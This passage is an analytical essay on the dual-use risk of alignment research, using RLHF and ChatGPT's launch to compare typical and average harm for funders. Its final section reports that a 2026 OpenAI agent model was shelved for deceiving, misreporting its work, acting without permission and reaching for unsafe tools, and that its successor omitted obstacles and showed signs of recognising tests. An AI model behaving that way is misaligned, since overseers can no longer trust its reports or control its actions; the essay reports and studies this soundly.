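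Advance judgments of dual-use risk can help identify which harm to worry about. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that methods for preventing harmful output also give malicious actors better tools for censorship and manipulation. A funder who asked only whether a project would speed up AI would miss this risk. The size of the harm depends mostly on who controls the models, and it could be large even if the technique attracted no investment.

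### Typical harm and average harm

Suppose a funder values a project's safety benefit at 3 units, and the median harm it would do by speeding up AI is 1 unit. If the harm is the product of three uncertain numbers, each with the same factor-of-three uncertainty as in the example of ChatGPT's uptake, a few very large outcomes raise the average harm to about 6 units. The project then has a net benefit of 2 units if the funder uses the median harm, but a net loss of about 3 units if the funder uses the average.

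The harm stays below the project's 3 units of benefit in about 72% of cases, so a researcher who does one such project can probably say afterwards that it was worthwhile. In the worst 5% of cases the harm is at least 23 units, and these cases make up about 60% of the average harm. A funder who judges projects by the typical case and backs 20 independent ones has a 64% chance of funding at least one that falls in that worst 5%. The 20 projects together bring 60 units of benefit and, on average, about 120 units of harm.

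That is the main reason to prefer the average. It also applies to researchers who do only one project each, because the harms add up across the field no matter who funds the projects. But the average depends heavily on a guess about the spread. If each of the three numbers is uncertain by a factor of two instead of three, the average harm is only about 2 units and the project passes under either rule. It starts to fail the average rule at a factor of about 2.4, and nobody has measured the uncertainty in safety research precisely enough to say whether the true factor is above or below that.

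The benefit may be skewed as well. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano defended his early work on RLHF by arguing that people can hardly work on harder alignment problems before they have built the basic solutions. He thought they would learn more about how RLHF fails by building and studying systems than by arguing about it. He also worried that an alignment community that avoided anything useful to companies might never learn to put theoretical proposals into practice. If one of these advantages proved decisive in controlling a dangerous system, the benefit would be many times larger than in the typical case. If the benefit has the same spread as the harm, a typical benefit of 3 has an average of about 18, and the project passes easily.

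Some of that average may not be real, though. Christiano accepted that if his whole approach to alignment was impractical, most of the benefits would not be real, and that this would be a powerful argument against RLHF. In the example, if the benefit is 18 units when the approach works and zero when it fails, its expected value is more than 6 only if the approach has a better than one-in-three chance of working. He was also too optimistic about timing. A first version with language models and a prototype of what he wanted to build on it both took about two and a half times as long as he expected.

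### Rivals a few months behind

So far the example has assumed that nobody else would develop the method for two years. If rivals are only four months behind, the project brings the method forward by four months, a sixth as long. If harm is proportional to that head start, the average harm falls from 6 units to 1, and a benefit of 3 now justifies the work.

This is the usual form of the argument that someone else would have done it anyway, but it leaves out what happens to the benefit. If the benefit is having the method sooner, it also shrinks to a sixth, or half a unit, and the project still fails. Christiano thought it valuable to do RLHF early in order to start on the next problem, a benefit that is worth less if rivals are close. He also wanted to push people towards something cleaner and more flexible than the hacks they might otherwise use, a benefit that could last even if rivals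 were about to produce a hack of their own.

| Assumption | Typical harm | Average harm | Typical benefit | Average benefit | Go ahead, judging by the typical case? | Go ahead, judging by the average? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm skewed, benefit certain | 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 | Yes | No |
| Benefit as skewed as the harm | 1 | 6 | 3 | 18 | Yes | Yes |
| Benefit uncertain by a factor of three in all | 1 | 6 | 3 | 5.5 | Yes | No, but it is close |
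| Rivals four months behind, benefit lasts | 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Rivals four months behind, benefit shrinks too | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | No |

The typical case favours going ahead in every row, so it is a poor test. The average depends especially on how sure the funder is about how far behind the rivals are. If they can only be four months or two years behind, and the benefit lasts, the funder should go ahead only if it is at least 61% confident that they are four months behind. The threshold is above 50% because wrongly going ahead does more harm than wrongly holding back.

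Some effects of an early launch are just as large when the head start is short. If the launch permanently brings new companies into the race, as Habryka feared, having rivals close behind reduces the harm by less than the example assumes.

### What each side would have a funder look at

Habryka's approach is to look for the commercial bottleneck and ask whether the research removes it. In the example, he would use the wide spread for techniques that remove a bottleneck and a much narrower spread for everything else. This would have picked out RLHF in 2021, and it draws on facts that a funder can check, such as why companies are holding products back. But its accuracy depends on the funder's theory of what customers want. Even OpenAI's own managers, who had a strong incentive to find the bottleneck, spent part of autumn 2022 on specialist chatbots.

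Christiano would start with how replaceable the work is and how small a share of AI progress comes from safety researchers. For a funder, this is a default to drop when the details of a case are strong enough. He and Habryka were closer on method than on the facts. Christiano thought critics of RLHF mostly had not engaged realistically with the details, while Habryka said he had been arguing from the details for two years.

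Steiner challenges the default itself, arguing that one more alignment paper can matter more than the size of the AI field suggests. He takes rough figures of 300,000 people working on AI and 300 on alignment, a ratio of 1,000 to one. But the ICML conference in 2022 had only about 50 papers on making deep learning robust, so one good paper on robustness would be a fiftieth of that year's work. Many of those 50 were aimed at present-day products. Alignment researchers choose the kind of robustness that matters for very powerful systems, and Steiner guesses that they have about ten competitors there.

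The last step is a guess, and a large share of a small subject may still be a small share of AI progress. Even so, Steiner's numbers show how much Christiano's default depends on which group one counts. Steiner used RLHF as his example because Christiano worked on it for alignment before profit-seeking researchers took it up.

Steiner imagines research as a game with a technology tree, in which each technology that players unlock makes others easier to reach. The aim is to unlock a safe form of superintelligent AI before an unsafe one. Whether research helps depends on what it leads to and on what the other players want. He recommends sketching the part of the tree that a project would affect and writing short stories about the project's intended and other uses. He worries less about alignment research that makes existing products 5% better than about research that unlocks a completely new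 capability.

ChatGPT is hard to classify under that last distinction because it affected investment mostly by changing what people believed about language models. Someone looking only for new capabilities would have classed it as the milder kind. Steiner allows that alignment research could make larger systems worth building before anyone knows how to make them safe, and the stories he recommends could include the public being surprised.

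*Dual-Useness is a Ratio*, a short forum post, proposes comparing how much a technique speeds up AI with how much it improves the chance of a good outcome, instead of asking whether the technique is alignment or capabilities. It criticizes RLHF for helping a great deal with the alignment that companies need to sell a product, and not much with the alignment needed to stop a superintelligence from killing everyone. A ratio is useful for comparing projects that compete for the same money. It does not avoid the problem of size, because the example's ratio of benefit to harm is three to one in the typical case but one to two on average.

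The post also predicts that people sent to do alignment work inside an AI company will look for a project with a good ratio, fail to find one, and settle for one just good enough to defend to their friends. Researchers who have many ideas and are willing to drop them will probably, according to the post, choose better than those attached to one big idea. A funder can favor researchers with many ideas without forecasting anything.

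The decision to publish comes after the decision to fund, so the people making it know more. For RLHF, 2020 was a natural time to estimate the commercial effect again, because the method began to look ready for products then. Steiner thinks a researcher who learns something surprising, or changes their mind, has a good reason not to publish. Otherwise he is sceptical of secrecy, because secrets lose their value quickly and publication attracts money and talent to a field. His general rule is that if it would be bad for other people to know something, one should mainly avoid doing the research. This rule makes the funding decision matter most, even though people make it when they know least.

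### The release may have set the size

The reaction to ChatGPT was so large in good part because OpenAI put a tuned model on a free web page. A researcher judging the dual-use risk of RLHF in 2020 would have had to forecast that decision too, although other people would make it.

Christiano estimated that the launch had an effect of one to four weeks, compared with a few days for his own research. He told Habryka that it was reasonable to regard the launch as "a really destructive decision by OpenAI", though he rejected the $10 billion estimate at the time. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because one covers a single person's contribution and the other a whole company's product. But if the comparison is even approximately right, a funder who studied the technique and ignored the launch would have missed most of the risk.

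In the example, if the company could stop the harm from ever exceeding 10 units, the average harm would fall from about 6 to 2.6, and a project with a benefit of 3 would pass. The harm would reach that limit only about one time in nine. A funder might therefore do better to negotiate how a company will release a product than to try to improve the forecast.

The limit has to be real, however. OpenAI's leaders described the launch to staff as a "low-key research preview". Calling it a preview warned users to expect faults but did not limit how many could sign up. The only limit was the servers, which failed. OpenAI already knew how to limit access, since it had opened DALL·E to 200 invited users and then let in about 1,000 a week. At that rate, ChatGPT would have had fewer than 5,000 users by New Year.

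Even with a strict limit on users, information about ChatGPT would have spread. A few thousand people could have posted plenty of screenshots, and researchers at rival companies would have been among the first to try the chatbot. DALL·E had a waiting list, and other companies still released image generators after it. An invitation system would probably have slowed the press coverage and the panic at Google, which responded more to ChatGPT's popularity than to its technology, but it is hard to say by how much.

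Jan Leike drew a different lesson from the launch. He told Heaven that it is very hard to anticipate the real safety problems before a system is in use, so OpenAI emphasized monitoring how people used ChatGPT and reacting. He added that the company should still deal in advance with the problems it could foresee. This policy is sensible for misuse, because if users find a way to get dangerous instructions out of a chatbot, OpenAI can see it happening and retrain the model to stop giving them.

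The policy works less well for harm that comes from how competitors react. By the time Google declared its code red, three weeks after the launch, OpenAI could have learned from monitoring that ChatGPT was starting a race, but taking the chatbot down would not have undone what Google's managers had learned. Monitoring helps with this kind of harm only if the company releases the product in stages small enough that it can stop before rivals learn that the public wants it.

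### Whether ChatGPT is a fair example

One might object to drawing any lessons from ChatGPT, since people discuss it for its large effects. Most safety research never noticeably affects the AI industry, and people rarely write histories of that research.

Christiano's work on debate and task decomposition needed models about a hundred times bigger than he had expected. Those would be larger than GPT-3, so nobody had one in 2020. A funder who had refused to support this work for fear that it would remove another commercial bottleneck would have prevented no harm for years, and would have lost whatever the researchers learned. Applying the same caution to every technique that companies might one day pay for would hold back safety research considerably.

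Selection also weakens the evidence that forecasts like these are uncertain by a factor of three rather than two. In the example of ChatGPT's uptake, the chance of reaching a million users was about 3% if each of the three numbers was uncertain by a factor of three, and about 0.2% if each was uncertain by a factor of two. Before accounting for selection, this result favours the factor of three by 18 to one.

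But if people chose ChatGPT as their example because it did best, relative to expectations, out of 20 similar products, we should compare the chances that the best of 20 would do so well. Those chances are 49% with the wider spread and 3.5% with the narrower one, so the result still favours the wider spread by 14 to one. If they chose it out of 1,000, the chances are almost 100% and 84%, and the result hardly favours either spread.

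The strength of the objection therefore depends on how many products might have taken ChatGPT's place. Before 2023, few companies had released a new kind of AI product to the public, so 20 is a better estimate than 1,000, and the wider spread still holds. Counting every published safety technique would give a larger number, but most of those techniques never became part of a product that anyone could adopt. The calculation is also about users, and the harm from speeding up AI could be more or less predictable than user numbers.

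The objection is right about typical projects, and it would refute a rule that assumed every useful safety technique would have a huge effect. But a rule based on averages already accounts for projects with no commercial effect, so the objection doesn't refute it. Several such projects and one with an enormous effect are typical of a skewed distribution.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

The bottleneck question has since come up again with agents, AI systems that companies now sell to carry out long tasks for a user with little supervision. Customers have to trust an agent to stay within its instructions and report honestly on what it did.

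In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says the model fell short in alignment tests, which assess whether a system follows human intent. It was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when doing so could be unsafe.

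Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within what it is permitted to do while still letting it push through obstacles. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes her as saying that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off".

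OpenAI had already been selling alignment as a feature. *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of the previous model, described that model as the company's most aligned and told customers they could delegate tasks with more confidence in its judgment. One test measured whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI attributed the progress to changes at every stage, from choosing pre-training data to grading answers during reinforcement learning. These are OpenAI's own tests of its products, but the company evidently thought customers would care about them.

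A company had a more capable model but decided not to sell it because of how it behaved, so research that fixed the behaviour would have let the company sell it. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the Wall Street Journal called the decision one of the clearest signs yet that misbehaving agents could slow the industry. If they can, better alignment can speed it up again.

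The size of the loss is much harder to estimate. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Depending on which day in October OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1, the public waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a better model. The delay gives a rough lower figure for the loss from the missing alignment, but converting it to money would require knowing how many customers would have bought more in those weeks, when they could still use GPT-6 Astra. The delay may also overstate the loss from this failure, because OpenAI had paused training of its most capable systems after several security incidents and might have held back the model anyway.

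The benefit to OpenAI could also be far larger than a few weeks of sales. If agents become reliable enough for companies to hand them whole areas of work, the techniques that made them reliable would be worth much more, just as tuning was worth more once the public could try it. An estimate based on the autumn of 2026 could therefore be too low, as one based on InstructGPT's sales in early 2022 would have been.

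OpenAI's standard seems to have had limits. The *GPT-6.2 System Card*, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates the new models about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. It also has a separate section on "blocker deception". OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 partly over how it reported its work, yet it released a model that was worse than GPT-6 Astra in one kind of honesty. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* leads with professional work and lower costs, and lists safety and alignment sixth of seven topics. Alignment seems to have been more a minimum standard for release than OpenAI's main selling point.

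Research that gets a model over such a standard could now speed up AI directly, as well as by attracting investment, because it lets developers elsewhere use a model that can help with AI research. RLHF did not have this direct effect in 2022. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released publicly to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, the ability to help with AI research.

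Someone deciding today whether to fund work on keeping agents within their permitted scope would have good reason to expect commercial gains, but should estimate their size with a wide range. Competition between AI companies is also closer than it was in 2020. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and both companies need trustworthy agents to win business customers. They would probably do much of this work without outside money, so a grant would add less harm than RLHF's developers may have added. It would also add less benefit if it only made the method available sooner. A funder could make a net benefit more likely by choosing the parts of the problem that companies are least likely to pay for, such as detecting deception in systems that recognise when someone is testing them. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than its predecessor.
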